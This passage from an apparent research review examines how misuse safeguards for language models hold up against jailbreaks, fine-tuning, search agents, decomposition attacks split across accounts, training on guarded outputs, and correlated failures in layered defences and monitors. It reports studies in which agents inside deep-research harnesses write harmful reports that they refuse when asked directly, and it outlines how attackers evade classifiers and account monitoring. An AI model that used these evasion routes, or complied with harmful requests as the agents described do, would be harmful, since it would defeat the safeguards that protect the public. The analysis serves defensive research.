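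When the agent then searches, each query is a few ordinary words, which gives refusal training little to react to. A classifier can do better if the provider shows it the query together with the original request. Removal may make the searches worse, since a model that never saw specialist documents may lack the terms that lead to them. Wording made a large difference in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), where an agent found 16.8% of the relevant Wikipedia articles on a test of multi-step retrieval, and 49.7% after the researchers optimised its queries. They used a model with no knowledge removed, so the result doesn't measure how much difficulty removal would add.

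When the agent opens a page, the text supplies the missing knowledge just as a pasted passage would. Filtering the training data then no longer helps, though circuit breaking still might. The provider can also use a classifier to discard hazardous pages from the search tool before the model receives them.

In the last step, the agent writes the report. This combines facts from different pages, so the harm is most explicit here and easiest for an output classifier to detect. The model could also still refuse, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* that it often doesn't. They trained two probes on the activations of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, one to detect harmful content and the other to detect whether the model is inclined to refuse. They then applied both at each stage of WebThinker, an open-source deep-research agent.

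While the agent browsed, the harmfulness probe rated the retrieved pages as neutral. By the writing stage, the probe consistently registered harm, but the refusal probe still detected little inclination to refuse in the model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the roles that the software assigns to the model, such as "writing assistant", which present the work as a professional task.

### How search tools affect refusals

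Yu and colleagues sent harmful requests to four small open-weight models and to GPT-4o-mini, with and without search. For comparison, they also tested public versions of the open models that had been modified to remove refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests refused in one of their two test sets.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web with safety instructions | No search, refusals stripped |
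|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | Not tested |

Access to the open web lowered the average refusal rate from 84% to 61%. The individual figures have margins of error of up to 12 points, but the drop appears in every row. Instructions to consider safety before searching and before answering restored most of the lost refusals for three models, but almost none for Qwen and Mistral.

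On both sets of harmful requests that Yu and colleagues tested, every agent refused more often than the stripped version of the same model without search, though in one case by a single point. Their claim that agents often behave less safely than these stripped models fits some of their tests of social bias.

These figures show a change in willingness but not where a harmful answer gets its content. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closer to showing that in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, told eight open-weight models which page to fetch, and had GPT-4o score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of replies scoring at least 3 rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with one, and the average score rose from 1.80 to 2.66. Pasting the same page into the prompt without a tool call gave an average of 2.47, so most of the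 increase came from the text rather than the act of fetching it.

The order of events explains some of the rest. When the model fetched the page and received the harmful request only in the next message, the average fell to 2.44. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it afterwards. A provider could use this order for documents that a user selects, but a search agent needs the request to decide what to look for.

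Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour raised the score, to 2.25, but pages on unrelated subjects did not (1.72). The harmful details in the replies were often absent from the cautionary page, and the replies resembled what the model produces when its refusals fail. As in RAG-Safety-Bench, a relevant page seems to draw out knowledge that the model already has. Filtering should reduce this, although Nawal and colleagues didn't test a filtered model. It wouldn't help with every case, because some harmful replies take no specialist knowledge. For example, one model refused to write a bomb threat without a page to read, but wrote it after reading emergency advice for fire wardens.

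The effect was much weaker in some commercial models. Cautionary pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1, and those of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61. All of these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of how much developers differ than of how current products behave.

### Deep-research agents

The agent that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched one page and answered. Chen and colleagues tested the longer process with 313 harmful requests. When they asked QwQ-32B directly, a language model judge classified every reply as a refusal. When they ran QwQ-32B inside WebThinker, the judge classified 42% of the reports as compliant. Across the seven models they tried, the share of compliant reports ranged from 10% to 63%.

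They also report a cruder measure, which counts any reply without stock refusal phrases as a success. It gives much higher success rates for some models (87% for one with 7 billion parameters, compared with 32% from the judge). A small model can write a long report with neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so the judge's figures are safer to use.

Chen and colleagues then tested which of the agent's components mattered. Without web access, WebThinker complied about as often, but its reports scored 1.71 instead of 2.31 on a measure of harmful detail. They also added components to the standalone model one at a time. A research role, web access and long examples together brought compliance to 23%, compared with 42% for the full agent. In the formula from the first section, the multi-step process mainly changed the compliance condition, and the search mainly added knowledge. A developer who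 switched off web search would make the reports less detailed without restoring many refusals.

Better safety training helped but didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 refused every request when asked directly but complied with 10% when it ran inside WebThinker. Chen and colleagues also show that attacks on how an agent frames or plans its task can raise compliance further. For Gemini Deep Research, they report only individual cases in which it wrote detailed reports on harmful questions. These cases show that a commercial product can fail in the same way, but not how often.

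### Agents run by a provider

A provider sees every query, page and draft, and can stop the agent at any point. Nawal and colleagues tested how well a general-purpose classifier, Llama Guard 3, would use this access:

| What the classifier examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The page alone | Flagged 39.4% of pages that directly enable the harmful behaviour, and left 75% of all pages unflagged |
| The page with the harmful request | Flagged 86.1% of pairs, and none of 488 harmless pairs |
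| The page with a neutral request for a summary | Flagged 35.0% of pairs |

The classifier relied much more on the request than on the page. This is a problem for agents because they split one harmful request into many neutral ones when they plan. A classifier that sees only the current step would often face the conditions in the last row. A provider could pass the classifier the user's original request with every page, which should move detection closer to 86%, unless the user worded that request neutrally too.

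Filtering the final answers caught most of the harmful ones. It left 5.1% of the agent's replies harmful, compared with 3.6% for the same models without retrieval, but it flagged 21% to 25% of harmless replies, a rate few providers could accept. Specialised classifiers such as Anthropic's raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, but the bounty tests described earlier didn't cover search agents.

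Ordinary processing of search results offers little protection. When Nawal and colleagues replaced each page with a summary, harmfulness stayed 0.58 points above the level without retrieval. When they supplied only the passages most relevant to the request, which are the most likely to be on the harmful topic, it stayed 0.88 points above.

Chen and colleagues tried a monitor that adds up evidence over the whole task. Their harmfulness probe scores the activations at the end of each stage. Once the score has passed a threshold six times, the monitor stops the agent, discards the partial report and returns a refusal. This lowered compliance from 42% to 5% on the 313 requests, and from 35% to 4% on a second set of 100.

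The design suits the problem, since no single step has to look dangerous enough to justify a refusal. But a legitimate biologist's agent could reach six alarms as quickly as an attacker's. Chen and colleagues expect the monitor to refuse too much, and its usefulness depends heavily on how often it interrupts legitimate research, which they don't report.

### Agents run by the attacker

An attacker can build a similar agent from public parts. WebThinker is open source, and anyone could download the stripped models that Yu and colleagues tested. No provider monitors the agent's steps. The search engine receives the queries and websites receive the visits, but neither receives the goal or the finished report.

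Filtering is the only defence left, as with any downloaded model, and an agent can get around it by searching wherever the missing knowledge is on the open web. A fine-tuning attack would require the attacker to assemble tens of thousands of papers, but the agent needs only the pages relevant to the task and can look for them as questions come up. Unpublished material remains out of reach, and so does material that takes an expert to recognise, unless the agent can recognise it as the expert would.

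### Could a person search just as well?

O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that a person can use the same search tool as an agent to find hazardous information, so the model probably adds little. This objection is strong when the task is to find one fact on one page. It is weaker when the task is to read a hundred papers, notice which ones disagree and turn them into a procedure, because a novice with a search engine may not manage that.

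*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct evidence, a randomised trial. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The internet-only control group therefore corresponds to the person in the objection, who searches without a model's help.

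The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference in the models' favor was largest in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet only, though chance could still explain this (P = 0.059). People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

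Only nine participants finished in total, too few for the main comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group would finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, which estimates that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a lower chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling. The result is evidence against a very large effect, at least for these models and these users.

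The trial supports the objection for chat models of mid-2025. Those models retained whatever hazardous knowledge their developers had not removed, and no classifier blocked their answers, yet they added at most modestly to what novices could do by searching. A filtered model that had to look that knowledge up would probably have added no more.

The study by Hong and colleagues is much less informative about agents in 2026. The models' mistakes were part of what held the participants back. For the DNA assembly task, the models often proposed wrong sequences and reagents, and participants who used the models asked for materials sooner but chose correctly no more often. An agent that checks its proposals against published sequences or runs specialised software might avoid some of these errors. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of models with added tools,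 or to represent the worst case.

But better search wouldn't remove every obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. A novice given an excellent report on cell culture by an agent would still have to do the work by hand. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it didn't test whether a model helps someone obtain them.

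The trial also did not cover more skilled users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a later model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Such attackers can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they may gain a great deal from an agent that reads quickly, even if a novice gains little.

### Searching without background knowledge

If an agent is useful because it selects and combines sources, knowledge removal might still protect by making the model bad at both. There is little evidence on this. In the open-book test, filtered models received the one abstract that answered each question, so they didn't have to select or combine anything. They also weren't trained to follow instructions, so they couldn't have run as agents. Yu, Nawal, Chen and their colleagues tested many models as agents but didn't compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

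There are reasons to expect filtering to give some protection. Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. A filtered model might likewise be unable to judge between two contradictory papers, or to recognise a method that specialists know is unreliable but nobody has refuted in print. It might also repeat a poor source's errors, which an informed model would reject.

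A model that can search can look up the background knowledge it lacks. When it meets an unfamiliar term, it can find a definition and then a textbook chapter, and read both in seconds. Strong general reasoning would make this work better, and the models trained on filtered data that have been tested so far were far weaker than the models companies now run as agents. Missing basic facts are therefore likely to be a small obstacle for a capable agent. A lack of practical judgement is probably a larger one, though how much larger is a guess.

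A suitable experiment would train the same capable model with and without data filtering, give both versions live search, and ask each questions whose answers depend on several conflicting papers. The questions could cover a proxy subject such as medicine. Training a capable model twice would be the main expense.

When a provider runs the agent, filtering also gives it more chances to notice what the user is after. An unfiltered model can write a hazardous passage from memory, so the provider sees nothing until the draft appears. A filtered model has to search for the same facts, and the provider can check each query and page.

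## Attacks that none of the three safeguards stops

Filtering can withstand a long fine-tuning attack, and circuit breaking can stop a model from using a pasted passage, but neither safeguard can do both. An attacker who has the weights can defeat either one by fine-tuning the model and then pasting in the passage. Three other kinds of misuse also get around the safeguards. In two, the attacker sends the guarded model only requests that its developer wants it to answer. In the third, the harm requires so little knowledge that removing knowledge from the model would not help.

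### Fine-tuning combined with supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models and then gave them the open-book test, where the prompt contains the abstract that answers the question. None of the defences resisted this combination of attacks, not even filtering with circuit breaking, which had given the best overall protection when the attacks came one at a time.

Two results described earlier suggest why. Fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, and filtering alone doesn't stop a model from using an abstract in its prompt.

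An attacker who has the weights can supply the removed knowledge by pasting text into the context, fine-tune the model to comply, and run it without a classifier. A customer who fine-tuned a hosted model could also paste in text, but the provider's classifier would still check the exchange. All three safeguards therefore fail together only when the attacker has the weights. Suppression that survived fine-tuning would change this, but earlier attempts to build it, such as TAR and RepNoise, failed under repeated attacks.

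The main protection outside the model is to keep the weights from the attacker. Developers can secure a closed model's weights against theft, but they have to decide before release whether to publish an open-weight model. Once an attacker has the weights, only measures that don't depend on the model can help. In DNA synthesis screening, for example, companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned the biology from a model or a textbook, but it can't stop someone who doesn't need to order DNA or who finds a company that doesn't screen.

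### A harmful project split into harmless questions

Some harmful projects break down into parts that many honest people also ask about. In a decomposition attack, someone asks a guarded model about each part separately and combines the answers elsewhere. Refusal training doesn't teach the model to decline these questions, because each is acceptable on its own, and the classifier isn't meant to block the answers. The developer has also kept the knowledge in the model because honest users need it. Every exchange is one the developer meant to allow, and the harm arises only from combining the answers.

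A safeguard that evaluates each exchange separately can't refuse an attacker's question without also refusing a student who asks the same one. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the original had already classified the question correctly.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns from permitted answers. They compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the exchanges:

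leakage = p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%. Multiplying by the final confidence gives the second rise a hundred times as much weight, which makes sense because an attacker who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on WMDP-Bio questions flagged as unsafe by Llama Guard 3, the same classifier that guarded the model under attack. With one attacking model, decomposition scored 0.95 on this measure of leakage, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. With another, the scores were 0.59 and 0.28. Decomposition also triggered the classifier less often. The attacking models were small and the questions were multiple-choice, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to stronger systems or longer projects.

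Glukhov and colleagues also show why a limit on each answer is hard to turn into a limit on the whole attack. If every answer leaks at most ε, then k answers can leak up to k·ε, plus a term for what the answers reveal jointly. To cap the total, the provider must allow less leakage per answer as the number of questions grows. The simplest defence they consider returns an empty reply at random. Suppose an answer could leak at most one unit, and the provider wants to keep the total over 50 questions to one unit. Even if the joint term is zero, each answer may leak only 0.02 units on average, so the service can answer only 2% of questions that could leak a full unit. Honest users who ask those questions also get answers only 2% of the time. They prove that any defence that caps leakage in this way also limits what honest users can learn.

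An attacker can also split a project between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A guarded frontier model will do the hard part, and a weaker open-weight model will often do the harmful part. They tested this by having models write code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never produced it, and Llama 2 70B alone did so about 3% of the time at best. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time.

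The gain was smaller when the weaker model could already do much of the work. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. All these models are old, and GPT-4 graded the code in place of security experts, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The result matters mainly for testing, because the frontier model never wrote anything harmful and a developer who tested it alone would have judged it safe.

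Knowledge removal could still help if part of the project requires specialist knowledge that few honest users need. A filtered model couldn't supply that knowledge, so the attacker would have to find it elsewhere. Neither team compared filtered and unfiltered models, so it is unclear how often this would stop a project.

### Monitoring across accounts

If the harm is visible only across several exchanges, the provider has to examine them together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues for monitors that do this across separate conversations. Anthropic identified one such attack by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It reported in 2025 that the attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets by dividing the operation into innocent-looking tasks.

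*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for these patterns as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from all accounts. If the request scores fairly high, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether to refuse. This second check is rare enough that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

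The new monitor was tested on cyber tasks that an attacker had divided among accounts, mixed with 100 times as many benign conversations. It caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the benign conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55%. To catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor had to disrupt 4.3% of benign conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary one.

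This is an improvement, but the false-alarm rates are high for a large service. A provider with a 1.47% rate would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of every million benign conversations. Real services probably have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as the amount of benign traffic becomes very large.

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked, and used the results to improve it. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt across sessions. But the researchers say it doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

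### When the provider can't link the accounts

Grouping similar requests doesn't reveal who will combine the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations. In one, three strangers each ask a harmless question for their own reasons. In the other, a single attacker asks all three questions through accounts that the service can't connect. If the accounts, wording and timing are the same, the situations differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the service, so any rule the service applies will give the same result in both.

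If honest requests look just like the attacker's, the service can stop the attack only by sometimes refusing one of its parts to everyone who asks. Sun and colleagues derive the best that any such defence could do. For a single protected task, their result simplifies to

share of attacks stopped ≤ β / (d · (R − (R − 1)·β))

where β is the share of honest requests that the service refuses, counting repeated attempts. The quantity d is the share of honest users who want the least requested part of the task, and R is the number of times a user tries before giving up.

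Suppose the service can tolerate refusing 1% of honest requests, and 5% of honest users want the least requested part. If everyone tries once, the best defence stops 20% of attacks. If everyone tries up to five times, it stops only 4%, because honest users also repeat their refused requests and each refusal counts towards the 1%. If the provider instead accepts that 1% of honest users never get an answer, the best defence still stops only 20% of attacks, however often people try.

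When honest users have established accounts and the attacker has to use new ones, a service can treat a new account as a warning sign. This helps against an attacker who makes one fixed attempt, but the advantage disappears if the attacker can try again and learn from what the service allows. In the experiments, an attacker who adapted this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't.

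Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 artificial cyber tasks and 11,393 honest requests for parts of those tasks. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of the honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. One defence kept a single record of the answers given to all users, as if one person held them all. It stopped every attack but refused 22% to 25% of the honest requests. A hypothetical monitor given the identity of whoever would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests.

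Brown and colleagues' monitor probably did better because it faced easier traffic. Its benign conversations came from ordinary coding and web use, so few honest users would have asked for exactly what the attacker needed. Sun and colleagues chose honest requests to match the attacker's. Public data doesn't show which situation is closer to real traffic, and the answer may differ by subject.

A provider can improve its chances against these attacks by collecting information that the requests don't contain. Identity checks could connect several accounts to one person, and charging for new accounts would make opening many expensive. Sun and colleagues also suggest limiting each user's permissions. These measures somewhat reduce honest users' privacy and access, and they work only as well as the checks behind them. They also don't show a provider what someone asked a competitor's model.

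### Training another model on permitted answers

An attacker can also train an open-weight model on answers that a guarded model's safeguards allow. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that this closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

An attacker can train an open-weight model on a guarded model's answers to harmless requests. The guarded model's safeguards apply only to those harmless exchanges. The attacker later sends the harmful request to the open-weight model, where they can remove the refusals and run no classifier.

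Filtering the guarded model's training data would probably do little, because the permitted answers can pass on general competence in a field, which the developer wants its customers to have. Filtering the open-weight model's training data might do more if the harmful task also requires facts missing from those answers, but the attacker could then supply them in the prompt.

Securing the guarded model's weights doesn't help either, since the attacker never needs them. The provider's best chance is probably to notice the volume of requests, because a training set usually takes many answers on related subjects. It could then review or limit the accounts collecting them. But many honest businesses also send requests in bulk, and an attacker who spreads the collection over unconnected accounts is again hard to notice. Controls on physical materials would still apply, because they don't depend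 on which model gave the advice.

### Harm that needs willingness more than facts

Knowledge removal works only if the harm requires information that the attacker lacks and the model can't supply after the removal. Abuse and harassment rarely require such information, since almost any fluent model can write an insult.

O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues (2025) and a team led by Li (2025), not the one behind WMDP, removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it.

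This seems to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation that distinguishes knowledge from propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts, such as the result of a virology experiment, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data, so filtering out those documents also removes the facts. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. It doesn't depend on precise facts, so there may be no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it.

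O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini's chat models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They used 250 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge whether the model tried to comply with each one and how well it succeeded. Filtering added only slight resistance to fine-tuning and made the model substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Circuit breaking was effective on these models, while training them to give compliant but incompetent answers was not.

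The results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations, because the biology models were larger than Maini's, had no chat training, and were scored on correct answers instead of compliance. A cleaner experiment would remove specialist facts from one copy of a training set and toxic text from another, train the same kind of model on each, and attack both in the same way. The claim about knowledge has some independent support, since Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that filtering gave lasting protection, in models of up to 500 million parameters.

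Cyber misuse fits neither category well. It takes considerable skill, but much of that skill is ordinary programming, which a model learns from a large share of its training data. If a developer removed documents about particular attacks, the model might still be able to work out similar ones from its knowledge of software. Cyber safeguards may therefore have to rely more on refusals, classifiers and account monitoring than biology safeguards do.

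Abuse and similar harms almost never depend on knowledge that could be removed from a model. Refusal training and classifiers can still work on a hosted model, but not against someone who has the weights. Protecting the weights of frontier models makes little difference, because small open-weight models can already write abusive text. The remaining defences are on the services that receive the text. A social network or email service can block a message or suspend its sender without knowing whether a model wrote it.

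## How much protection layering adds

A developer that hosts its own model can use all three kinds of safeguard at once, so an attack has to get past each one. An extra layer adds less protection the more often it fails on the same requests as the others.

### Two layers and one request

Suppose two safeguards examine the same harmful request, and the attacker gets an answer only if both fail. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

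P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to work out what a second safeguard is worth.

Two layers that each fail on 10% of requests fail together on 1% if their failures are independent. If the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.09, and they fail together on 5.5%. The second layer then stops 45% of the requests that get past the first, instead of 90%. It is still useful, but a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the attacker's chances by a factor of more than five.

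The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods for aligning AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards against misuse.

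These rates describe a single attempt, and most attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who makes 20 has an 18% chance of at least one success against the pair with a 1% failure rate, and a 68% chance against the pair with a 5.5% rate. Repeated attempts help much less against knowledge removal, because asking again can't produce a fact the model never learned. The failure rate of knowledge removal is better understood as the share of hazardous questions the model can still answer.

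### Layers that an attacker can switch off

If an attacker can switch the second layer off, p₂ is 1. The term under the square root contains the factor 1 − p₂, so it is zero, and the formula reduces to p₁ whatever the correlation.

If knowledge removal, refusal training and a classifier each failed against 10% of prompt attacks, independently of one another, all three would fail together in one attack in 1,000. But someone who steals or downloads the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the classifier, leaving only knowledge removal. The failure rate would then be at least 10%, a hundred times the rate for prompt attacks, and fine-tuning on the missing subject would raise it further.

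When an attacker supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, filtering is the layer that almost always fails, and only the refusals and the classifier can still stop the attack. A layered system's failure rate therefore means little unless the developer also states what access the attacker has.

The table below shows how well each safeguard resists the five classes of attack. "Holds" means the attacks tested recovered little of what the safeguard was meant to withhold. "Partly holds" means the outcome depended heavily on the method, the system or the attacker's effort. "Measured" means researchers tested that safeguard against that attack, often with small models and proxy knowledge. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from a related experiment or from the access the attacker has. The last row assumes that a provider runs the agent.

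| Attack | Pretraining filtering | Unlearning | Circuit breaking | Refusal training | Runtime classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreaks | Holds (measured) | Partly holds (inferred) | Partly holds (measured) | Fails (measured) | Partly holds (measured) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Partly holds (inferred) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (measured) | Partly holds (measured) |
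| Possession of the weights | Partly holds (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (inferred) |
| Text in the context | Fails (measured) | Partly holds (measured) | Holds (measured) | Partly holds (measured) | Partly holds (measured) |
| Agents that search | Fails (inferred) | Partly holds (inferred) | Partly holds (inferred) | Partly holds (measured) | Partly holds (measured) |

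Several of these verdicts are close calls. Circuit breaking is rated as holding against supplied text because it resisted original abstracts, but nobody has published a test with rewritten ones. Unlearning is rated "partly" in the same row because crude methods damage the model's ability to understand text on the subject, while better-targeted methods don't. The classifiers in the last two rows were mostly general-purpose models, which may be much weaker than the specialised systems frontier developers run.

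The table also has more columns than there are independent layers of protection. Unlearning and circuit breaking are both vulnerable to fine-tuning, so adding either to a filtered model adds little protection against someone who has the weights.

### How often two layers miss the same thing

Measurements of ρ are rare. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports some for systems that check an agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before the agent carries them out. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on 560 actions that a system should block.

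Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%, so the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.43. The pattern rules missed more on their own (13.4%), but only 1.3% of actions got past both the rules and one of these judges, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

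Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

N = ln P(all fail) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual failure rates. The pair of judges comes to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The earlier example with ρ = 0.5 comes to 1.26. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and four judges together were worth 1.65. The rules plus one judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

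A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much protection it would add to the others. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rules, which cut the rules' misses by a fifth. But the new patterns caught nothing that a team of three judges had let through, because the judges already stopped the actions those patterns covered.

The result suggests that a second language model reading the same text is a poor extra layer, and that a different kind of check is better. It doesn't show that pattern rules would work against weapons requests. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set drawn from subjects they didn't cover. Nobody was trying to evade the system, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

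### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured what happens when the attacker adapts. They point out that "correlated failure" can mean three different quantities.

A researcher can attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and compare which harmful requests succeed. This shows whether two safeguards are weak on the same requests, but not how often they fail on the same prompt, which is the rate the formula requires. The prompts that beat them may be quite different, and each safeguard might have stopped the prompt that beat the other. A developer ultimately needs to know how often an attacker beats the assembled system. That rate has to be measured separately from the other two, because one layer can change what the next one receives.

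The experiment added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. An 8-billion-parameter guard model classified prompts and answers. Two linear probes read the model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. Two simpler filters flagged improbable text and odd tokens. A system prompt encouraged refusals, and a wrapper ran several slightly altered copies of each request and took a majority vote. An automated search, which was given the identity of the safeguard in place, then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated each search three times.

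The researchers first made a comparison that earlier work had lacked. They ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards and checked whether it succeeded on the same requests each time. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. The correlation between attack results on two different safeguards would have to exceed this figure before it could be attributed to the safeguards.

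No pair had a correlation clearly above 0.62. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the 0.62 figure differed by up to 0.094. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations near zero because it blocked almost everything, which left few failures to compare.

Even so, the safeguards did not fail independently but on many of the same requests, mainly because the model complies with some harmful requests more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how readily the undefended model complied with each request, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. A safeguard stack can therefore have a high ρ even if its members work in completely different ways. To lower ρ, a developer might do better to work on the requests the model complies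 with most readily than to look for a new kind of detector.

In the test on shared prompts, four of the seven layers a developer would have counted did almost nothing. Two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts and both passed on the model's own answers, so the correlation is not evidence of a shared weakness. The other two blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. One of these was the middle-layer probe, which had stopped 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the 300 prompts that the search had tailored to evade it.

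### The assembled system

Nearly all of the protection came from the guard model. Alone, it cut the attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03, while five of the other six safeguards barely changed the rate. With all seven in place the rate was 0.02, too close to 0.03 to count as a difference in this experiment.

The effect of layering is easier to see with the guard removed. The strongest of the six remaining safeguards let through 65% of attacks on its own, and all six together let through 57%. They would have let through 47% if an attack could beat the stack only on requests where it had beaten every safeguard separately, so layering helped less than half as much as expected from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

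The guard held up less well against a second automated attack, which got past it 19% of the time with about one thirtieth of the search effort. That attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard at all, so the guard seems to have prevented few of its successes, probably because its prompts read more like ordinary requests. A failure rate of 3% or 19% therefore depends on the attack as much as on the guard, and so does any figure a developer computes from it.

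The protection a whole pipeline gives also depends on whether the attack was designed for it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a pipeline that let through 0% of severely harmful requests under generic attacks and 71% under an attack designed for that pipeline.

The numbers from Alotaibi and Ahmed may not hold for current systems, because the two models they tested, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, date from 2023 and each attack was a single message. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, attacks succeeded so rarely that the results were too unstable to compare anything against, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.50 between repeated runs. The comparison without the guard did hold up on Llama 2. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 1.3% predicted from the separate tests and 5.3% for its strongest single layer.

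The method also works worst for strong safeguards, where the answer matters most, because they produce few failures and estimating a correlation takes a fair number. Bounty hunters found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system, which is not enough to compute a correlation.

### Removal as a layer of a different kind

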